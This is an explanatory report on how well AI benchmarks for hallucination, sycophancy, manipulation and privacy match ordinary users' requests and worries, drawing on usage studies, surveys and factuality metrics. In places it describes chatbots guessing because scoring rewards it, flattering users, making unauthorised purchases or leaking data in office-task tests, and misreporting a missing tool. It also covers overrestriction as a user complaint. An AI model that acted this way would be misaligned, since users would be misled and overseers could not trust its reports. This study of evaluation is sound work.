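# Whether AI benchmarks answer the questions ordinary users ask

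## What is a benchmark, and when does it answer a user's question?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring what a system does with them. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a chatbot, and journalists and buyers use them to compare chatbots. Some of these scores are named for things ordinary users worry about: hallucination (presenting a false or unsupported statement as fact), sycophancy (agreeing with or praising a user beyond what the evidence supports), manipulation, and privacy. But a score may not measure what users mean by the same word, and judging whether it does requires knowing how the score was produced.

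Chatbots run on language models. A language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and continues it fragment by fragment, calculating at each step which fragments are likely to come next. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of text, then adjusts it so that the continuations read as helpful replies. The program usually picks at random among several likely fragments, so the same prompt can produce different replies, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that any of them is true.

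### From test items to a ranking

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. One of its examples is GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, where the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Each item is a short word problem, and the scoring rule gives the model 1 if its answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. The model's overall score is its average across all items, and these scores can be used to rank models.

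Even this simple average can be read in two ways. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the listed questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is less certain because a different draw of questions would have given a different average, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Rankings are weaker still when the best models have similar scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of sixty widely used benchmarks in which twenty-nine showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the leading models' scores were so close that small gaps meant little.

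### How testers score a response

In a multiple-choice test, the model picks from a list of answers and a program checks its choice. Scoring is easy and leaves no room for dispute, but people rarely give a chatbot four options, and the format cannot show whether the model would have produced a false option unprompted. In a test scored by exact match, the model writes a short answer and a program compares it with a reference answer. The two overlap, since a program can also check a chosen letter by exact match. Exact match suits numbers, names and dates, but works poorly when a good answer can be worded in many ways. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact match for at least part of their scoring.

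Tests of advice, flattery and manipulation have no reference answer, so testers often use an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the response and grades it against written instructions. About 17% of the reviewed benchmarks used one. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes an early result in which strong judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on general chat tasks. It also cites later evidence that judges favour their own writing and that the order of two answers can change their grades.

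The 80% figure needs care because some agreement happens by chance. If a human and a judge each pass 90% of replies at random, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. A common correction, called kappa, divides the agreement observed beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance. In this example, an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that raw agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than chance-corrected agreement for all 21 judge models it covers. It also doesn't help much that a judge repeats its own verdicts, because a judge that always prefers whichever answer comes first is perfectly consistent.

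The grading instructions matter as much as the grader. HealthBench, a test of health advice, awards points for meeting a list of criteria, and longer replies have more chances to meet them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report that accompanies the model's release, therefore also gives scores adjusted for length. On the same replies, GPT-5.1 leads the older GPT-5 by 64.2 to 63.1 before the adjustment and trails it by 50.9 to 57.7 afterward.

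In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), government testing bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warn that the decision to automate can favour what a machine can easily score over what testers want to measure. They advise testers to check automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

Tests also differ in how many exchanges they involve. A single-turn test consists of one prompt and one reply, while a multi-turn test is a conversation of several exchanges. The human side of that conversation follows a script or comes from a simulated user, which is another language model playing the person. Unlike a script, a simulated user can react to what the model has just written. OpenAI uses simulated conversations about mental health because some failures emerge only over long exchanges. It grades every reply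 in these conversations, whereas its standard tests grade only the last. Multi-turn tests take more computing to run, so *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) left them out of its comparison of 56 benchmarks.

### Construct validity

Honesty cannot be measured directly, as height can. Social scientists call such a property a construct. To measure a construct, test makers must operationalise it, which means turning it into specific items and a scoring rule. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting score reflects the construct. The idea comes from psychological testing in the 1950s, which dealt with constructs such as personality.

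A benchmark's items should represent the whole domain it is meant to measure, including the parts that are awkward to test. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's AIME score is a poor guide to its arithmetic on large numbers.

A benchmark has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematics benchmarks, whose scores should converge to some degree if they all measure mathematical reasoning. A benchmark has discriminant validity if its results are distinct from those of tests of other things. If a privacy test ranks models in the same order as a mathematics test, it may be measuring general ability. Neither check is conclusive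 for language models. As Desai and colleagues point out, two tests of "reasoning" may disagree because one is bad or because each rests on a different and defensible idea of reasoning, and few benchmarks have been validated enough to serve as the standard for the rest.

A user mostly needs to know whether a high score predicts good behaviour in actual use. Realistic tasks make that prediction easier to believe, but fewer than one in ten of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. An artificial task may also predict real behaviour well, but its makers then need evidence of the link. Only about half of the reviewed articles offered any evidence of validity.

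A benchmark can be valid for some claims and not for others. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but they doubt that the same score measures logical reasoning in general.

### Turning "does it make things up?" into a score

A tester who wants to address this worry with a number has to make at least five decisions, and each one leaves out part of what the user wanted to know.

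Trivia questions with one checkable answer are easy to grade, but they reveal little about how well a model summarizes a long document or advises on a tenancy dispute. A test can also use hard cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that draws on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. This is a sensible way to find out whether a new model repeats old mistakes, but it cannot show how often the model makes mistakes in everyday use. OpenAI warns against reading it that way because it expects the error rate on such conversations to be much higher than in ordinary traffic.

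A tester can count false statements or count replies that contain one, and the results differ because a reply can contain many statements. In OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 12.7% of the older model o3's claims were incorrect, while 22.0% of its replies contained at least one major incorrect claim. A model can also misreport its own work, which a score from factual questions would miss. OpenAI tests one such case separately by setting a task that needs a web search, making the search tool unavailable, and checking whether the model's final message admits the limitation.

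Benchmarks often give no points for abstaining, i.e. replying "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) names eight widely cited benchmarks that mark each response right or wrong and give no credit for expressing uncertainty, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes the same criticism of influential tests. If a model would be right with probability *p*, a guess scores *p* on average and an abstention scores 0, so guessing never does worse on average. If a wrong answer instead loses *k* points, a guess scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%.

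In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, model A answers all of them and gets 60 right, while model B declines 40 and gets 55 of the other 60 right. Plain accuracy ranks A first, by 60 to 55, although A has made 40 false statements and B only five. A user who worries about made-up answers would probably choose B. Rewarding abstention can also mislead. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a test of 100 questions without supporting text, in which every abstention counts as correct and every answer as a hallucination. A model would score perfectly on this test by declining every question, and would be marked down for giving a true answer from memory.

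Testers have a good reason to turn off web search, since a model with internet access may look up the benchmark's answers, a problem the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes. Without search, the score reflects what the model retained from training. But many people use a chatbot that searches the web, and for them the score doesn't show which errors a search would correct or which new ones would come from a bad or misread page.

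Finally, a benchmark that asks each question only once hides inconsistency. NIST describes two tasks, one on simple tables and one on logical fallacies, on which a group of models averaged roughly the same 83%. The models' results were more consistent on any single table question than on a single fallacy question. A user who asks once sees only one of these varying results. In a conversation, the risk of error also accumulates. If every reply had an independent 5% chance of containing a made-up claim, the chance of at least one in ten replies would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real replies are not independent, because later ones build on earlier ones, so the rate for single replies isn't enough to calculate the risk over a whole conversation.

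### The model and the product

Most tests examine a model, but people use a product, which is an app or website where a company surrounds the model with standing instructions, web search, memory of earlier chats, filters and data policies. The standing instructions, or system prompt, are text that the model receives before the user's first message. *AISPA* (2026) covers 88 system prompts from real AI products, including 37 from general-purpose chatbots.

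Testers usually bypass all this and send prompts through an API, which lets software query the model directly. Some do so on purpose. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) used an API to observe the models with minimal added safeguards, and it cautions that commercial assistants built on the same models may behave differently.

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts through the API and the ordinary chat window of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They tested seven systems on nine benchmarks, ran every item five times and submitted the paired prompts within seconds of each other. Scores were 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, but the gap was sometimes much larger. One test of sycophancy presents a personal conflict and then a version with the moral roles reversed.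 Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse on this test in the chat window, where it more often sided with the writer both times. The API and chat-window rankings only partly matched, with an average correlation of 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

The researchers then tried to reproduce the chat window's behaviour by adding publicly circulated system prompts to the API requests. On the systems they had prompts for, the average size of the gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. They could not confirm that both routes used exactly the same version of each model, so version differences may explain part of the gap. They also switched off memory and, where they could, web search. Their result is good evidence that an API score does not automatically carry over to the chat window, but weaker evidence of how large the gap is for a person with months of stored chats.

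The product can also do better than the bare model. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks designed to give them chances to make unauthorised purchases or leak data. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a bad outcome in 18.8% of cases without the company's policy on when to ask for confirmation, and in 8.0% with the policy, which users get by default. Because a product can do better or worse than its model, no standard correction converts a model's score into a product's.

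### Four criteria for fit

A benchmark answers a user's question to the extent that it meets four criteria. It should measure the behaviour the user has in mind, even if the benchmark calls it something else. The test requests should be similar to the user's, in conversations of similar length. The system tested should be the product people use, with the settings they have. The result should be a number the user can interpret, such as the share of ordinary replies that contain a serious error. A user can't tell from a score of 71 on a truthfulness index how often to expect problems. A benchmark that doesn't fully meet these criteria may still be useful for a narrower purpose. For example, a test on conversations that users flagged can show that a model makes fewer errors than its predecessor on the same hard cases, but not how often either model makes errors in everyday use.

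OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol come closer than most scores to meeting the last of these criteria. The company took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use of their data, had the new model write its own final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would violate its harassment policy. It checked the method by running it on the previous model and comparing the estimated rates with that model's actual ones, which typically differed by a factor of 1.2. The situations are close to real ones and the number is easy to understand. However, the forecast only partly covers the system people use, because it measures what the model writes and not what the whole product lets through. It also counts violations of OpenAI's own policy, which may differ from what a user would call harassment.

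## What do ordinary users ask of AI, and what do they worry about?

A benchmark can match users' requests and worries only if its makers know what those are. Researchers learn about requests mostly from chat logs, and about worries mostly from interviews and surveys. These sources cover different groups of people, and their results depend on how researchers chose their categories.

### What people type

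*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers ChatGPT's consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. The researchers used automated classifiers to sort a representative sample of conversations. Nearly 80% fell under three topics: practical guidance (which includes tutoring and how-to advice), seeking information, and writing. Programming and self-expression made up small shares. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of all use.

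OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, also divides messages by purpose. Users wanted information or advice in 49% of messages and a product, such as a draft, a plan or code, in 40%. The other 11% involved personal reflection, exploration or play. The same three topics still led a year later, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which puts the number of users above one billion. Requests involving images and other media were growing fastest and had reached 7.8% of messages. All these figures leave out business accounts, so they probably understate technical work, but that matters less for a study of ordinary users.

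Many people can rely on a use that makes up only a small share of messages. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, found that 49% used chatbots, 42% used them to search for information, 20% for medical advice and 10% for emotional support. That means about two in five chatbot users have turned to one for medical advice, and one in five for emotional support. A benchmark that sampled messages in proportion to traffic could include few requests for emotional support, even though a fifth of users have made them. Many people also see AI answers without opening a chatbot, since 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results.

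Broad topics also hide what people want to know. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), which has the same title as Chatterji and colleagues' paper, covers the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a total of 202,590 conversations. In each country, 55–64% of use was personal. When software grouped the conversations without preset topics, health and wellness was the largest group in India and Brazil, and Urdu–English translation was the largest in Pakistan. OpenAI's "practical guidance" category includes both questions about symptoms and questions about religious practice, although a mistake about symptoms may do more harm. The participants were paid online workers, two-thirds of them men, so the figures don't represent whole countries.

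By the end of the period, roughly a fifth of these conversations were mainly expressive. That figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 11%, because Roy Chowdhury and Garimella defined the category differently and counted conversations instead of messages. One of the two researchers read 400 expressive conversations and found that nearly all also contained a request. One user listed their symptoms and asked what a newly prescribed medicine does. A factual test would normally include only the question about the medicine, because it has a checkable answer. It would not show whether the chatbot noticed that the medicine was a bad match for the symptoms.

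In India, 88.6% of conversations in which people wanted a task done were in English, compared with 68.7% of expressive ones, mostly because the two kinds covered different topics. An English-only test therefore represents task requests better than expressive conversations.

The AI company Anthropic found that when people asked its chatbot, Claude, for personal guidance, 27% of the conversations were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. A false or flattering answer in any of these areas could affect a real decision.

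The mix of requests depends heavily on whose logs a researcher uses. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) draws on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and classifies 14.7% of Australian conversations as practical guidance, compared with 28.8% in OpenAI's global data. But WildChat's users chose a non-standard interface, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella consider such collections skewed towards technical users. The gap may therefore reflect who uses WildChat more than how Australians use ChatGPT. Test makers who take prompts from public logs face the same problem.

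### How well benchmarks cover these uses

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, compared how people use language models with what benchmarks test. They started from a Danish study of more than 18,000 workers and took the work tasks for which ChatGPT could halve the time needed. They sorted these tasks into six kinds of help, then checked these categories against more than four million Claude prompts that Anthropic had matched to a US database of occupational tasks. The 100 most common tasks accounted for just over half of the prompts, and each of these tasks fitted at least one of the six kinds of help.

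Next they gathered about twenty benchmarks from the release documents of seven AI companies. They judged whether each used natural requests, had a sound standard of correctness, rewarded clear answers, covered a wide enough range and accounted for the time a user saves. They searched the wider literature where the companies' benchmarks left a gap. The shares below add up to more than 100% because one task can involve several kinds of help.

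| Kind of help | Share of use in the 100 commonest tasks | Coverage by benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | Covered |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | No widely adopted benchmark |
| Generating text and ideas | 25.5% | Weak |
| Finding information | 16.6% | Covered |
| Summarizing | 16.6% | Weak |
| Structuring data | 4.0% | No widely adopted benchmark |

The gap in reviewing work is the most serious for ordinary users. Such reviews include checking homework and commenting on the tone of an email. A person who asks for one needs to be told what is wrong with the work rather than flattered.

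Even "weak" may overstate how well benchmarks test summarizing. Miller and Tang preferred the MRCR benchmark, which scores a model on retrieving specific passages planted in a long artificial text. That is arguably closer to searching than to summarizing. A model could do well on MRCR and still omit the most important clause when summarizing a lease.

Their comparison is narrower than its title implies. It is based on work tasks, but most ChatGPT messages are not about work, so it barely covers questions about users' own health or relationships. They also compared models on scores from May 2025 and did not consider HealthBench, which tests health advice, so their list of gaps is incomplete and out of date. The mismatch they found is still a good reason to ask which requests a benchmark score is based on.

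### What Claude users said worried them

The largest body of evidence on worries is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. Over one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude. The 80,508 people who took part lived in 159 countries and spoke 70 languages. Claude asked a set list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers, and classifiers built on Claude then labelled the transcripts.

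The question about worries was whether AI could develop in ways contrary to the person's vision or values. It invited people to talk about AI in general, and they raised everything from unemployment to human extinction. Four of the labels bear most directly on how a chatbot treats its user:

| Label | Share of respondents | What Anthropic counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | 26.7% | Hallucinations, inaccuracy, fake citations, the effort of checking |
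| Surveillance and privacy | 13.1% | Privacy violations, data exploitation, tracking, mass surveillance |
| Overrestriction | 11.7% | Excessive safety measures, blocked legitimate requests |
| Sycophancy | 10.8% | AI that is too agreeable and encourages delusions |

These labels don't correspond neatly to benchmarks with similar names. Someone who fears government surveillance counts towards the 13.1%, even if they don't worry about what their chatbot does with their messages. Overrestriction matters because a company could reduce false or harmful answers by making its chatbot refuse more often, which would make complaints about overrestriction more common.

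Individual users can also have opposite complaints, with one finding a chatbot too stubborn and another finding it too agreeable. A Brazilian employee had to take photos to convince an AI that it was wrong, while an American said that Claude had reinforced a mistaken view of their family's problems. A flattery test that rewarded a model simply for refusing to change its answer would miss the Brazilian employee's complaint.

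Anthropic could give each interview several labels. Respondents raised 2.3 distinct concerns on average, and the shares for the 13 main concerns add up to about 194%. The 26.7% is therefore the share of people who mentioned unreliability at all, not the share who named it as their top concern. EMSNow's *What Do 81,000 AI Users Actually Worry About?* comes close to confusing the two when it calls unreliability "the biggest fear" and gives that figure. Unreliability was the concern that people raised most often, but for many of them it wasn't the main one. Worry about jobs and the economy, which 22.3% raised, was the best predictor of a person's overall attitude to AI.

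Anthropic also used classifiers to search each full interview for five pairs of benefits and harms. In this analysis, 37% of people described unreliability as harming decision-making, and 22% described AI as improving it. This was the only pair in which the harm came up more often than the benefit. The 37% is higher than the 26.7%, probably because the classifiers considered everything a person said instead of the answer to one question.

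The 37% is made up of 29% of respondents who had seen unreliability first-hand and 8% who expected it. By contrast, 4% had seen job displacement and 14% expected it. This makes unreliability one of the better-grounded worries in the interviews, but the figures don't give an error rate, because a person who found one fake citation in a year counts the same as a person who finds one every day. People who worry about unreliability also haven't necessarily stopped relying on AI. Nearly half of the lawyers had run into unreliability themselves, yet lawyers were also the most likely to report that AI had actually helped them make decisions.

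The sample limits how far these results generalize. Everyone in it was an active Claude user who had found it useful enough to keep using. In the Pew survey, only 6% of US adults used Claude, while 44% used ChatGPT. Claude asked about hopes before concerns, which may have led people to dwell on the positive. The results also depend on the mix of countries, because 17% of respondents in Western Europe raised surveillance and privacy, compared with 7% in East Asia.

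### What people outside that sample say

Privacy looks much more prominent in surveys of the general public. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% of US adults expect increased use of AI to make their personal information less secure, while 3% expect it to become more secure. The question was about AI as a whole, so the answers could reflect fears about cameras or data brokers as well as chatbots.

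Half of adults never use a chatbot. In *Why don’t people use chatbots?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked these non-users whether each of five possible reasons was a major reason, a minor one or no reason at all. Lack of interest was the most common, cited as a major or minor reason by 83%. Concern about how their personal information would be used followed at 79%, and distrust of chatbots' accuracy at 76%. Privacy was a major reason for 54%, and accuracy for 45%. In addition, 55% said they didn't know how to use chatbots, and 14% thought others would judge them for it.

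Privacy ranks slightly ahead of accuracy among non-users, whereas Claude users raised unreliability twice as often as privacy. People who care most about privacy may stay away from chatbots, in which case interviews with users will understate the concern. The format of the questions could also explain much of the difference, because agreeing with a reason on a list takes less effort than thinking of one.

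The format of a survey can greatly affect how many people report a worry. For the first Anthropic Public Record, Anthropic (2026) commissioned the polling company YouGov to show 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over a list of 20 possible harms from AI. In this survey, 52% were worried about misinformation, compared with 13.6% in the interviews. The populations and the thresholds for counting someone as worried also differed. Anthropic counted anyone who chose at least the second-lowest of five levels of worry, so neither percentage is a definitive measure of how many people worry about misinformation.

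### Where manipulation appears

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons. None of the concerns that Anthropic reports from its interviews is labeled manipulation. The closest may be autonomy and agency, which 21.9% of respondents raised. Anthropic defines this concern as AI making decisions without oversight, people becoming passive, and forced adoption. But one quote under that heading is much closer to a fear of manipulation than the definition is. A student in Japan felt that even their own last remark wasn't their own opinion.

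Other labels cover people who use AI to manipulate others, not chatbots that manipulate the person they are talking to. The malicious use label includes scams, and the misinformation label includes propaganda. Adding these shares together wouldn't produce an estimate either, since the same person may appear under several labels.

This survey evidence gives no figure for how many people worry that a chatbot will manipulate them. None of the five reasons that Gottfried and colleagues offered to non-users concerns manipulation. Anthropic names only some of the 20 harms in its announcement of the Public Record results. These include job loss, dependency, misinformation, criminal use and surveillance, but not manipulation.

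A low figure would not be very reassuring anyway. Users can check whether a citation exists, but they may never realise that a chatbot has manipulated them. Testers therefore can't rely on complaints to detect manipulation and have to measure how chatbots affect people's beliefs and choices.

### The worries as testable questions

A test of any of these worries has to specify what the chatbot does, in what situation, and with what result for the user. The usage studies show that searches for information, health questions, and requests for feedback and personal advice are all common enough to include. The result is harder to measure because much of it occurs after the reply, when the user believes the answer, acts on it or finds the mistake. Privacy also depends on what the company does with the conversations it stores, which the model's replies can't reveal. The table gives one workable version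 of each question.

| Worry | Testable question | Behaviour | Situation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It makes things up | How often does an ordinary reply contain a false claim that matters? | Presents false or unsupported statements as fact | A search for information, a health question or a summary, with the product's usual settings | Share of replies with a serious error, and how often users notice it |
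| It flatters me | Does it agree with me when the evidence is against me? | Endorses or praises beyond what the evidence supports | Feedback on a draft, or advice on a conflict over several exchanges when the user tells one side | Share of conversations that leave the user more confident in a mistaken view |
| It manipulates me | Does it change my mind or my choices by unfair means? | Deceives the user or exploits a weakness such as fear or loneliness | A decision about money, health, politics or a relationship | Change in beliefs or choices, compared with people who received only honest reasons |
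| It leaks what I tell it | Does my information reach people or uses I didn't agree to? | The chatbot reveals personal details, or the company keeps or shares them | The user confides something private, then returns later or connects the chatbot to email or other apps | Share of cases in which information goes somewhere the user did not expect or accept |

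## What do short factual tests say about how often a chatbot makes things up?

The easiest way to check whether a chatbot makes things up is to ask it questions with short, known answers and count how many it gets wrong. These tests measure what researchers call short-form factuality. They are cheap to run and leave little room for argument about what counts as an error. But testers can calculate several different percentages from the same answers, and none of them is the chance that an everyday reply contains a false statement.

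### SimpleQA and its three grades

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 questions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time. For example, question writers could ask which city Barack and Michelle Obama met in, but not where they met, because the city and the law firm would both be right. A second person answered each question without seeing the first person's answer, and the researchers kept only the questions on which the two agreed. They estimate that about 3% of the final set is faulty, for instance because reputable sources contradict each other.

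The questions also had to be hard for the models available at the time. Writers looked at four replies from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one reply was wrong. One question that met this requirement was "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?"

A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, while a wrong answer counts as incorrect even if the chatbot hedges it. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, and declined 1.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and declined 35.0%. GPT-4o gave more correct answers, but also about 25 more incorrect ones per 100 questions.

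Wei and colleagues combine the grades into an F-score, the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. GPT-4o scores 38.4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 35.0, so the F-scores alone don't show most of the difference between them. The F-score also rewards guessing, as the researchers acknowledge. If a model attempts *A* of *N* questions and gets *C* right, its F-score is 2*C*/(*N* + *A*). On average, one more guess adds 1 to *A* and the guess's probability of being right to *C*, so it raises the F-score whenever that probability is more than half the current F-score. For example, a model with an F-score of 40% gains from any guess that is more than 20% likely to be right.

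### What corrected and replaced it

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), who work at Google, found in *SimpleQA Verified* that the original set contained wrong reference answers and repetitive questions, including 119 that asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and checked conflicting sources. They also replaced many exact numerical answers with acceptable ranges, so a model that answers 8,333 UN volunteers is no longer marked wrong because the reference says 8,282. The final set has 1,000 questions.

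In the 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with an F-score of 55.6, ahead of GPT-5 at 52.3. Claude Opus 4 scored only 28.3, mostly because it attempted 35.5% of the questions while Gemini attempted 98.9%. When they did answer, Claude was right 54.1% of the time and Gemini 55.9%, so a person deciding whether to believe an answer would have had little reason to prefer Gemini, despite its much higher score.

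Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a newer benchmark that treats declining to answer as better than guessing wrong. Its original 6,000 questions, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An AI system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out easy or ambiguous ones. Each model receives instructions to give only the answer, or to say if it doesn't know, because that is better than being wrong. A second model grades the response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

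The main score, which runs from −100 to 100, adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts a point for each incorrect one, and divides the total by the number of questions. In November 2025 the best of 36 models, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. The current version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 on this version. The two versions aren't directly comparable, but the newer one is harder, so the change in questions can't explain the rise. The best models have become better at answering these questions, declining them, or both.

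### What the "hallucination rate" counts

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate. It considers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and gives the share of them on which the model answered incorrectly:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the highest of four recent rates. The company's October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, reports a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort. The rates for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon were 11% and 4%.

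The first figure covers only the questions that GPT-6.2 Astra didn't get right. The model gave wrong answers to 59% of those and mostly declined to answer the others. It ranked second for the share of all questions answered correctly, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

An invented example shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Two models take a test of 1,000 questions. Model A answers 900 correctly, guesses wrongly on 59 and declines to answer 41. Model B answers 400 correctly, guesses wrongly on 66 and declines to answer 534.

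| What a user might ask | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often will it give me the right answer? | Correct / all questions | 90% | 40% |
| How often will it tell me something false? | Incorrect / all questions | 5.9% | 6.6% |
| If it gives me an answer, how likely is that answer to be wrong? | Incorrect / (correct + incorrect) | 6.2% | 14.2% |
| If it can't give the right answer, how likely is it to give a wrong one? | Incorrect / (all questions − correct) | 59% | 11% |

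B does better only in the last row, the hallucination rate. A gives fewer false answers, and its answers are more likely to be true. The hallucination rate still matters to someone who plans to ask questions at the edge of what a model can answer, such as those about obscure case law. B's tendency to decline is valuable to that person.

The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose B learns the answers to 300 of the questions it used to decline and nothing else changes. It still gives 66 false answers, but it now misses 300 questions instead of 600, so its hallucination rate doubles from 11% to 22%.

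Real models show a similar pattern. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, and GPT-5, at high effort, had a rate of 81%. But Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, compared with 39% for GPT-5. Leaving partly correct answers aside, about 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, and about 56% of GPT-5's. Users had about equal reason to distrust an answer from either model, although GPT-5 gave more than twice as many wrong answers in total. An even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, once had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, at 1%, but a model that declined every question would score 0%.

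The late-2026 leaders don't reverse in this way. Gemini 4 Carbon has a lower hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 and is also the safer source on these questions. The main score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so accuracy can be calculated from the main score and the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Claude Opus 5.5 got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Of the answers each model gave, about 7% of Gemini's were wrong, compared with about 21% of Claude's. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% hallucination rate needs more careful interpretation. Its main score isn't among the top three, the lowest of which is 46, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

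Rates from different tests can be much further apart. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while OpenAI's launch post gave the same model a "hallucination rate" of 4.2%, which Fortune (2026) saw change to 2%. The 51% came from the older, easier set of questions, so the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show that it guesses more than GPT-6 Astra did.

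### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

The case for penalising wrong answers comes largely from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. The paper argues first about why a newly trained model makes things up, and then about why further training doesn't stop it.

The first part compares writing true statements with recognising them. A model can be used to sort a set of statements, half of them true and half false, by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. The paper proves that the model's rate of writing errors is at least about twice its rate of sorting errors. The bound is slightly weaker in practice, but the difference is small if every true statement has many false alternatives and the model's probabilities are realistic overall.

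Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern, and there are 364 wrong answers for each person. A model can't work out a birthday that appears only once or never in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in that data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the newly trained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if everything in the data is true.

A model could avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know, and developers do train models further to make them more reliable. According to the paper's second part, benchmarks undermine this effort, because developers want high scores and nine of the ten popular benchmarks in the paper's review give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses would average about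 2.7 points and give about 997 false answers. A model that always declines to answer would get no points and rank last on accuracy.

If a test penalizes wrong answers, guessing raises the expected score only above a certain level of confidence. The paper's remedy is to choose that threshold, *t*, state it in the instructions, and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. (For 75%, the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) If a model is 80% sure of an answer, giving it earns on average 0.8 points under plain accuracy and 0.6 with a 50% threshold, but loses on average 1 point with a 90% threshold. AA-Omniscience's main score subtracts 1 point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to the 50% threshold.

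### Objections to the argument

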